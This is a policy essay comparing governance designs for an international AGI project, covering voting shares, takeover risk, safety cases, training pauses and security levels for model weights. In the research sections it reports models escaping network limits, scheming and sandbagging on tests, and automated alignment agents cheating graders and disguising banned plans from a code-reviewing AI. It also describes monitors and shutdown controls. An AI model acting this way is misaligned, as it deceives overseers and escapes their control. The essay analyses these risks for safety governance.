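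The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly, much as Gavi does with vaccines. It could also offer access to reward states that accepted limits on their own AI. A model good enough to persuade states to accept those limits might be too dangerous to share, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use its AI for non-peaceful purposes. They propose no voting rules for either body.

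Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep the AI companies and let people, pension funds and governments everywhere buy shares in one or more of them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. In one of his examples, investors from a single country could hold up to about 20%. The industry already works much like this, so the design would be much easier to set up than the others, and private investors would cover most of the cost.

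Bostrom argues that his plan would also be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. But wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. His example has three classes of stock, whose shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of the total and one-vote shares made up the rest, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He offers these vote counts only as an illustration and would prefer to spread voting power widely, but a company's founders might not.

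| Design | Members | Who decides | Who pays | Site | Development outside | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country | No rule given | Member states, no formula given | One neutral site | Illegal above a compute threshold | All members, equitably |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, others can buy in | Countries, by share; US has 52% | Members and investors | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Members need permission above a compute threshold | Owners, by share; 10% for countries that keep the rules |
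| US-led partnership | US, allies and companies | US government, after consultation | Governments and companies | US | Legal, but the project gets the newest chips first | Mainly the US; partners get access to models |
| AI Safety Project | States, companies and civil society | No rule given | Participants, no formula given | None given | Legal | Everyone, through published safety research |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | States and companies | No rule given | Members and development funds | None given | Legal | Countries with poor access to AI |
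| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Mostly private investors | Host country, with some data centres abroad | Legal or restricted, depending on the version | Shareholders and taxpayers |

### One vote under "Intelsat for AGI"

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52% of the votes. To deploy a new model the project had trained, however, it would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), because deployment counts as a major decision.

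The United States has 52% of the vote and needs 66.7% to approve deployment, so it must find another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so if no non-founding country votes in favour, all eight must agree, except perhaps one with a very small share. The United States could instead seek votes from countries that had bought into the project or received free shares. But it would still need the support of five other founders, so any four, such as Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, could block deployment, however few votes they held.

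The draft treaty omits the rule about founders. Under its text, opponents would need more than a third of the votes to stop a major decision. The eight smaller founders have only 15%, so they could not stop the United States if it won over enough other countries.

The plan also does not make clear whether the total used in the two-thirds rule includes non-voting shares, so the rule might not restrain the United States at all. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer as non-voting shares, countries would hold the other 77%, and the American 52% would give the United States 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds. If only voting shares counted, it could take every major decision alone under the treaty text. The same would be true at the beginning, before anyone had bought the 23%. A lawyer could fix this by adding one sentence that specifies which shares count.

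The list of major decisions matters as much as the percentages. It includes the choice of company, limits on the values the developers give the AI, deployment, the release of weights and changes to the treaty, but not starting or pausing a training run. A general policy on when development may continue would need two thirds of the votes. Within that policy, the United States could apparently order a larger run by itself, although the ability to stop at dangerous points is one of the main reasons for the project.

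The United States could also block any major decision, since everyone else together has only 48%. It could presumably use that power against a permanent agreement that reduced its share. Under the draft, the members will make a permanent agreement within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but the draft doesn't specify what happens if they fail.

### Could the project become a world government?

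The main objection to an exclusive project is that whoever controlled it might end up ruling everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, explain how this could happen without anyone planning it. The project's board would choose its AI's goals and whom it obeyed. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project would soon be the only one with superintelligence. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Other governments would regain power only if the project chose to return it.

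The argument assumes that the developers can align the AI. If they can't, the AI may end up in control instead. It also assumes that progress is very fast, continues for a long time and stays inside one project. MacAskill and Hadshar think that nobody knows whether this would happen but that the evidence does not rule it out.

They expect a private company to have the most trouble becoming a world government, because its own government could take it over first. A coalition might find it easier than a single country would, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong states outside to resist. Joint ownership could therefore make a world government more likely. The case for joint ownership depends on it reducing the risk of a dictatorship.

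MacAskill and Hadshar support that case with a simple calculation. Suppose the leader of any democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to seize power. A project under one leader then carries that 20% risk. If four leaders would have to conspire, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

The calculation assumes the leaders are independent, which they may not be. One reader replied to the essay that people in different democracies often divide along the same political lines, so their governments could fail together. The calculation also depends on how many leaders must agree. Under "Intelsat for AGI" the United States would make most decisions alone, so only one leader would need to agree to them. The project would get the benefit of four leaders only where the major-decision rules applied and the partners could enforce them.

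The plan includes some physical means of enforcement. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Bostrom suggests a similar scheme for his companies, in which several countries would each hold a cryptographic key. A data centre would run only while enough of those countries kept sending it signed approval.

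These measures would probably deter a hasty takeover. They would be less reliable against a determined one, because a government that controlled a building could try to disable its switch. It might also copy the weights while the model was running, since chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. A superintelligence could help with both. The partners would need to notice the attempt and act before the project became too powerful to stop.

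Other safeguards would be part of the AI or the treaty. Developers could train the AI to refuse loyalty to any one person or country, but the partners would need a way to check that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. MacAskill and Hadshar want fixed voting shares, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. They also want the first agreement to expire, so that people can design a better one with AI's help. But if an intelligence explosion took a year or two, a five-year interim agreement would cover the whole period in which someone could seize power.

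Bostrom would rely on property rights. A company and its government could each restrain the other, and rich and influential shareholders around the world would resist a seizure. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive with AGI could outwit or ignore the board, and even a company that followed its rules would leave its largest shareholders in charge of everyone else. They expect the government to step in anyway, in a hurry and without its allies.

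The allies in Belfield's partnership could threaten to leave and withdraw the chips, energy and researchers that the project needed. That threat would be strongest at the beginning and might no longer work once the project had a superintelligence. Most of these safeguards have the same weakness, because they depend on somebody outside the project keeping enough power to enforce them. Competing developers would check the project more reliably than a treaty could, but they would also bring back the race that the project was supposed to end.

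### Would committees be too slow?

Bostrom doubts that an international body could match the speed of a company. He also argues that, as AI progress accelerates, more will depend on the judgement of a few people in key positions, much as a military campaign depends on its commanders. Forethought shares the worry and adds that an incompetent bureaucracy could lose control of its own AI. To address this, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving the partners a say in only a few decisions and letting the United States run the project from day to day. Forethought describes most of this work as unfinished and does not plan to continue it for now.

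Slow decisions are dangerous mainly when the project has close rivals or when inaction lets something dangerous continue. If the members cannot agree to deploy a model, it stays in the laboratory and the delay does little harm, but if they cannot agree to stop a training run, it continues. A cautious project would therefore make approval difficult and stopping easy, perhaps by letting any two or three founders order a short pause. "Intelsat for AGI" gives the partners shutdown switches but no formal right to order such a pause.

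Intelsat's 60-day rule is one way to break a deadlock, but if AI progress were ten times faster than today, 60 days would bring as much progress as about 20 months does now. The members would need to agree in advance on what would happen in an emergency and who could act.

Setting up the project could take longer than any of its votes. Intelsat took two years to go from the American law that authorised it to the first international agreement, and Forethought considers that fast. The negotiators succeeded partly because they kept the group small and left the hard questions for later. MacAskill's plan uses both methods. Bostrom's plan would not need a treaty at first, which is an advantage if AGI could arrive within a few years.

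### Should China be a member?

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, but this is weak evidence that a Chinese rival to a joint AI project would too. Soviet satellite technology lagged behind, and most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so Moscow had little need for a global network. China already has strong AI companies and strong reasons to want its own AI.

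Belfield would keep China out and continue to restrict its access to advanced chips. He has argued that a rival unable to win the race could accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten force. He thinks a coalition would frighten China less than the United States alone, because it would be hard to persuade so many allies and companies to join a secret attack. The partners would also have to tell one another about training runs and could pass some of that information to China. But in his design the United States would have the final say and host the data centres, so Chinese officials might doubt that the allies could restrain it.

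"Intelsat for AGI" would let China buy in, though not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to have it as one. China has about 17% of the world's people, so its free allotment would be about 0.9% of the project, too little for a seat on the board, which requires more than 1% of the investment. China could buy more, but even if it bought the entire 23% on sale, it could not block a major decision by itself. A government with a serious AI programme would probably not give it up on such poor terms unless it had decided that the race was lost or too dangerous to continue. Bostrom admits that the chance to buy shares would not make America's rivals abandon their own efforts today.

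Hausenloy and colleagues would include China from the beginning, which would remove the most likely rival. Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. ITER, the international fusion project, shows that China, Russia and the United States can own a strategic facility together, and all three remained members after Russia invaded Ukraine. But ITER has nothing as easy to steal and use as a model's weights. Leaving China out would not eliminate the risk of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.

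Working with China would also be politically difficult. American law already restricts NASA from doing so on far less sensitive subjects. MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over a project that might one day govern the world. They cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a project of allies, which is lower but still worrying.

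China could instead take part in the agreement without entering the laboratories. Hausenloy and colleagues already separate broad membership from narrow access to research. In return for taking part, China could hold one of the keys that keep the data centres running, as in Bostrom's scheme, and could join other holders in shutting them down without ever seeing the weights. The United States would have to let a rival share the power to shut down its most valuable machines. China would have to stop its own frontier work in exchange for a shutdown mechanism that might fail when needed. Both would be large concessions, but easier to make than an exchange of model weights.

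## What the project would research and when it could build superintelligence

The project's researchers would have to learn how to align systems more capable than themselves. Each time they became able to train a stronger model, they would also have to judge whether they knew enough to do it safely. AI companies already do both, so the project would probably begin with their methods and many of their staff.

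### The research programme

Developers can read every number in a model's weights without learning why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out why by looking for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to ideas, plans or lies. OpenAI already uses a simple form of this, in which classifiers inspect the activity behind each fragment of text that a monitored model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed to run those models. Although classifiers can recognise the kinds of trouble researchers have seen before, they can't show that a model has no hidden aims, which is what the project would most want to know.

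Other researchers would test how models behave. With Petri, an open-source tool, an AI auditor invents a tempting situation, plays it out with the model over several turns and scores the worst thing the model does. Scheming is the hardest behaviour to catch, because a scheming model would try to pass any test it recognised. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes scheming as an AI hiding its true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals.

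Training methods need work too. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results, which often teaches the model to cheat the grader. OpenAI recommends cleaning up the practice tasks and penalising cheating. It also advises developers not to show automated graders the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If graders punished suspicious reasoning, the model might stop writing it down, and its overseers would lose one of their best warnings.

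The most ambitious researchers would look for designs that are safe from the start. Today's leading models learn to act on their own, but LawZero, a Canadian non-profit, is developing "Scientist AI", which it hopes will give reliable, evidence-based answers without having goals of its own. Such a system could advise scientists or serve as a safeguard on models that act on their own.

Nobody knows which of these approaches will work, so *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes giving each one its own team and letting teams merge if one direction looks especially promising. The paper is about a project under the US government alone, but most of its advice would suit a joint international project equally well. One of the main priorities it sets is finding out how hard alignment is, so that the project can stop early if it is not on course to succeed.

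### Alignment against Apollo's conditions

Apollo had a visible goal, known science and failures that people could learn from. Alignment meets each condition only in part.

Researchers can measure how often a model lies under pressure or obeys a harmful request, and check whether a new training method lowers the rate. But the main goal is a superintelligence that keeps doing what people intend after they can no longer check its work, and researchers can't measure success at that in the same way. A model with perfect test results might be aligned, or it might have recognised that it was being tested, so a government could announce success in good faith and be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell testing from real use and can deliberately underperform.

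Apollo's budget paid for the parts of a solution that NASA could already describe, but an alignment budget would pay for attempts to find one. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of NASA's fuel calculations. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". She contrasts this with nuclear power, where American regulators expect a reactor design to show that large meltdowns would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate such a rate partly from records of past pump and valve failures, but no such records exist for a kind of AI that nobody has built.

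People have survived every alignment failure so far and have learned from several. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company cut its training systems off from the live internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a model in training still got limited access on 20 September 2026 through a flaw in the network settings, and that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Investigators could study both incidents afterwards, as NASA studied the Apollo 1 fire. If a superintelligence escaped control, people might not survive to investigate, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such an escape could happen during training or internal use, before any release. Nobody knows at what level of capability failures stop being survivable, so the project would have to guess and leave a wide margin.

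### A staged decision to train a stronger model

Suppose the project has a model that behaves acceptably. Before training a stronger one, the team in charge would write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, a method that safety-critical industries have long used. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

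OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Several senior managers would review the documentation, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The September guidelines did not cover deployment, but by 18 November the company was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing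 frontier AI risk* (2026).

Outsiders would then check the case. In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to its models, code, data and staff for this purpose. One of them, Apollo Research, which has nothing to do with the Moon programme, is sending six people for four months to examine four claims:

- training did not reward the models for subverting their developers;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
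- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

A safety case for a new model could rest on much the same claims, but nobody can test the second claim or observe the third before training starts. The team must instead use evidence from the previous model and argue that the new one will resemble it. That argument is the weakest part of any such case, and reviewers should spend most of their time on it.

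OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but considers their access much narrower than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI's own executives, whose company profits from the model, also hold the vetoes in its guidelines.

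If the reviewers were satisfied, the project would start with a limited run. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale to gather more evidence of alignment. A joint project could make this routine by capping each increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025 OpenAI's rules required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would take seven doublings or three sixfold steps. If each review took two months, the doublings would add 14 months and the sixfold steps six months. Smaller steps make a sudden jump in ability less likely to surprise the testers, but the extra time would have to fit within the lead that exclusivity gave the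 project.

Staff would also need a way to stop a run partway through. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical team order a halt, with longer halts requiring more senior approval. One designated person would carry out the order and have no contact with the model, so that the model could not talk them out of it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

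After the limited run, testers would look for dangerous abilities and signs of deception while the model was still isolated, and a board would then vote. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority to approve each new stage: before training starts, after the main phase of training, before staff use the model in their own work, and whenever it gains access to new systems. If the team couldn't justify moving to the next stage, the project would remain at its current one, even if nobody had found a problem.

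In her design, a civilian board of technical experts holds the votes and the US president can order an immediate halt. A joint project would involve several presidents and prime ministers, so it would have to decide who could order a halt. "Intelsat for AGI" would give the smaller partners a say in deployment but apparently not in individual training runs, so their say would come too late if training itself can be dangerous.

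It would make more sense to give the vote on training to technical experts whom the partners appoint but cannot instruct. If founding governments could also order short pauses, one might order a pause to bargain over something else or to slow a project it disliked. A pause should therefore lapse after a few weeks unless the board confirms it.

### When the evidence would be good enough

The project would have to decide in advance how much evidence each stage required. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They also argued that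 people could lose control of even a well-aligned system if they could no longer understand it. A project that accepted this argument would need to limit capability as well as test alignment.

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. It suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A single project could avoid the first problem by scoring all its own models in the same way, but it would still have trouble judging how close its rivals were and would need another measure of reasoning.

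None of this gives a date for building superintelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. The pause might last years. Companies have so far stopped for much shorter periods. OpenAI paused once for 11 days and once for two weeks. Anthropic paused for six weeks, which delayed the first phase of training for new models, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. These pauses show that competitors can sometimes hold back without a monopoly. But OpenAI complained that pausing hurt it competitively, and a company that felt the effect of 11 days would find it much harder to wait for years.

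### Can money and AI labour speed up alignment?

A joint project could shorten the wait if extra funding sped up progress on alignment. One constraint is the number of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that AI will fill the gap. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, under human supervision.

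The best evidence so far comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one AI chip, saw the score and tried again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions.

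Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on even a single test scored zero overall.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%.

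The contest was unequal because the people submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine. The headline results also don't show that the methods made the small models worse at following precise instructions. This happened in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the study's check for lost abilities, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance.

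The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Some tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the AI that reviewed their code. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might.

In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. A weaker model that could align its successor would be very valuable to a joint project. But Sonnet 5 had optimised the training data against the same automated audit used to score the result, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting the data to the audit rather than from better alignment.

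Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent of this kind at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, plus the chips for training. A project with $100 billion a year could run a huge number of these agents, but they would soon run out of useful work because they can improve only what a test can measure. They could not measure scheming by a model that recognises tests, or a failure that first appears in a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to emerge only during tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

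Companies underinvest in designing better tests, checking the agents' work, and running long experiments on models powerful enough to show the worrying behaviour, so extra money would do the most good there. Only the experiments require a very large budget, and they are also the most dangerous of the three.

### LawZero

Two governments already fund a small project of this kind together. On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 and which develops Scientist AI. Germany is contributing €100 million, a little more than half the total, and Canada C$150 million, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero will hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its computing centre in Canada.

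The arrangement avoids most of the difficulties of a joint project. The two countries are supporting an existing non-profit, so they did not have to create an organisation, and they aren't asking anyone else to stop. According to BetaKit, LawZero says its non-profit structure will insulate it from market and government pressure, but two governments now provide much of its money. Their ministers described the investment largely in terms of jobs and national sovereignty, and each country is getting facilities on its own soil. If even friendly governments funding a modest research project want a visible return at home, the partners in a project hundreds of times larger will want much more.

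The sum is also small, since a project on Apollo's scale would spend as much in less than a day. LawZero can explore a design that companies have neglected, but it can't match their computing power, and Scientist AI is still in development. A system without goals may also be less useful than one that acts on its own. If so, customers in an open market would keep buying the riskier kind, and LawZero could succeed scientifically but change little unless governments restricted the alternatives.

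### Would one project narrow the research?

Companies and universities now try many approaches to alignment, but critics of centralisation fear that a single project would settle on one too early. Its directors would favour certain approaches, its staff would read the same internal reports, and a researcher whose idea they rejected would have nowhere else to test it on the most capable models. Research can easily narrow in this way, as it did among the automated researchers. When they worked on flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published technique, and when they worked on power-seeking, 95% belonged to one family.

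However, a narrow range of ideas did not obviously hurt the agents. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no link between how varied the ideas were and how much scores improved. When they forced two extra agents to propose only novel methods, the winning method did much better on power-seeking in a later audit, but worse on flattery. Sharing results seemed to help. In a single trial, agents that could not read one another's findings closed about 17% of the gap instead of 23%. Rival companies keep many of their results from each other, so a joint project might gain more from pooling results than it would lose from having less variety.

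That evidence covers only problems with a clear score. Where nobody can measure success, trying a variety of approaches matters more, because the directors can't tell which team is right. Separate teams would help only if they had separate leaders and a guaranteed share of the computing power. The project could also fund outside groups, such as LawZero, to do independent research on models below the agreed limit.

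### The case for a ban without a project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has warned about superintelligence for two decades and, like Miotti, wants governments to ban its development. They object to a joint project, whoever owns it, because a superintelligence will escape from an international laboratory as readily as from a company if nobody knows how to control it.

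Opponents of an exemption also argue that it causes problems wherever the limit is set. If the limit is so low that passing it is clearly safe, other countries will want to pass it for their own purposes and will resent the project's privilege. If it is high enough that passing it might be catastrophic, the project should not pass it either. A rule without exceptions would also be easier to defend in public, because governments would not have to explain why they could build a technology that was too dangerous for everyone else to build.

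Supporters of a project can reply that it does matter who builds superintelligence, because a monopoly has less reason to continue after ambiguous test results than a company with close rivals does. A ban would also become harder to enforce as algorithms improved, and someone might eventually break it without having solved alignment. A project could use the time before then to look for a solution.

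But much of that research does not require an exemption. The methods in Anthropic's study came from experiments on small models and still worked on larger ones, so researchers could do similar work under a ban. They could not study failures that appear only in systems above the limit. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can learn enough from weaker models to make the first stronger one safe. Nobody has shown that they can, and if they can't, the project's first attempt at superintelligence would be a gamble even if its board voted carefully.

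If the project followed its own rules, the two policies would be almost the same for now, because nobody could write a convincing safety case for superintelligence and the board would have to refuse to approve it. Critics can doubt that the project would follow its rules, since its funders and staff would be as impatient for results as NASA was to meet its deadline.

The safer version of the project would start with no exemption from the limit that applies to everyone else. Its members could raise the limit only by a separate agreement, after outside reviewers had accepted a safety case. This would slow the project and might leave it unable to study the most important failures, but it would keep the decision to build superintelligence away from the organisation that most wanted to build it.

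## Keeping the project's work secret

Outside reviewers can judge the project's safety case only if they see the work behind it, but everyone who sees that work could leak it. The project would have to protect the weights of its models and the methods that make them more capable, and decide how much of its safety research to publish. Leaked weights would do different damage from leaked methods or safety results, so one rule for all three would work badly.

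### What to guard and what to publish

A rival that steals a model's weights gets a finished model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. A thief could also strip out the safeguards, many of which are part of the weights, and pass the model on to others (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026), and nobody could then recall the copies.

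Weights are nevertheless the easiest of the project's secrets to contain, because leading models take up terabytes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte file out of the building would take more than 11 days. Most employees also need only to use a model, not to copy it. Open-weight models have benefits, since outsiders can study and adapt them, but an exclusive project would end its own monopoly by publishing its weights.

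Methods are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. A rival that stole this technique before it was published could have improved every model it trained afterwards, though it would still have needed chips, data and good engineers to train them.

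Some methods can be described in a few sentences, and limits on data transfers cannot stop a researcher from remembering them. Many engineers also need to know a method in order to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways methods could leak, and the experts they consulted thought even weak adversaries could exploit human failings such as careless talk at a conference.

Stolen methods would also help a rival get around a compute threshold. If methods kept improving at their average pace from 2012 to 2023, a rival that stole a year's worth of the project's advances could stay under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP while training a model that would otherwise have needed about 3 × 10²⁷.

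Publishing methods lets other scientists check and build on them, and it makes useful AI cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether wide sharing does more good than harm, and take no side. The case for publishing is weak for an exclusive project, because each published method makes it cheaper to break the rule.

Secrecy matters less for safety results, because a leak would mostly help a rival build safer AI, which the project's supporters should welcome. But some safety research also makes models more capable. Training with human feedback, for example, made models both better behaved and more useful. Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed the exclusive consortium MAGIC, point out that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, better understood model could also make the largest models stronger. They would vet research even before sharing it with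 scientists from member countries. Publishing a safety test also carries a risk, because a developer could train its model to pass the test without making the model any safer.

The project should publish its safety results by default, after checking whether they would help make AI more capable, and hold back details such as exact test questions. Outside scientists could then find the project's mistakes. If staff had to argue for publication each time, most results would probably stay secret out of caution and habit.

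### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept. They write that the US military hid the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This overstates how well the secret was kept. President Truman announced the bomb in August 1945, on the day it destroyed Hiroshima, and within a week the US government published a general account of the science. Soviet intelligence had known about Allied work on a bomb since 1941.

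General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided it into compartments so that people knew only what their own jobs required. Thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated uranium enrichment machines without knowing what the product was for, so they could not reveal its purpose. But the scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to solve its problems together, and their director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they talk freely among themselves.

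Klaus Fuchs took part in those discussions. In June 1945, before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He did not confess until January 1950. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, separately passed on information about the same design. Both were Americans, so a ban on foreign staff would not have stopped them.

By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The test, on 29 August 1949, used a close copy of the bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. The CIA had estimated that summer that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union a year or two. They could not save it more time because it still had to find uranium, build reactors to make plutonium and check that the stolen design worked.

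The spies had stolen methods, and a shortage of material limited what the Soviet Union could do with them. A shortage of AI chips could similarly slow a thief who stole methods, but it would do much less to slow one who stole a model's weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A year or two would also matter more in AI, especially if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

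The project could tell people who maintain data centres or label data only what they need to know for their jobs, as Oak Ridge did with its workers. Its researchers would work more like the scientists at Los Alamos, who could discuss their work with one another. In Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, agents that could not read one another's findings made less progress, and the same restriction would probably slow people too.

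Compartments can also make accidents more likely. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that staff at Oak Ridge did not know that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a chain reaction. Visiting physicists noticed the danger, and the Army had to let them explain some of the secret physics to the plant's engineers. An AI project could make the same mistake if the team running a model was not cleared to see another team's evidence that the model was deceptive.

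### RAND's five security levels

RAND sets out five security levels for model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts from companies, government and elsewhere. It defines each level by the attackers a developer should be able to stop, and each level adds measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
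| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

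A joint project would need SL5, since any state left outside would have every reason to make stealing its work a top priority. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has drafted a standard for this level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

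At SL5, guards would routinely inspect devices, and the developer would write critical software itself or buy it from an extremely reliable supplier. Engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone.

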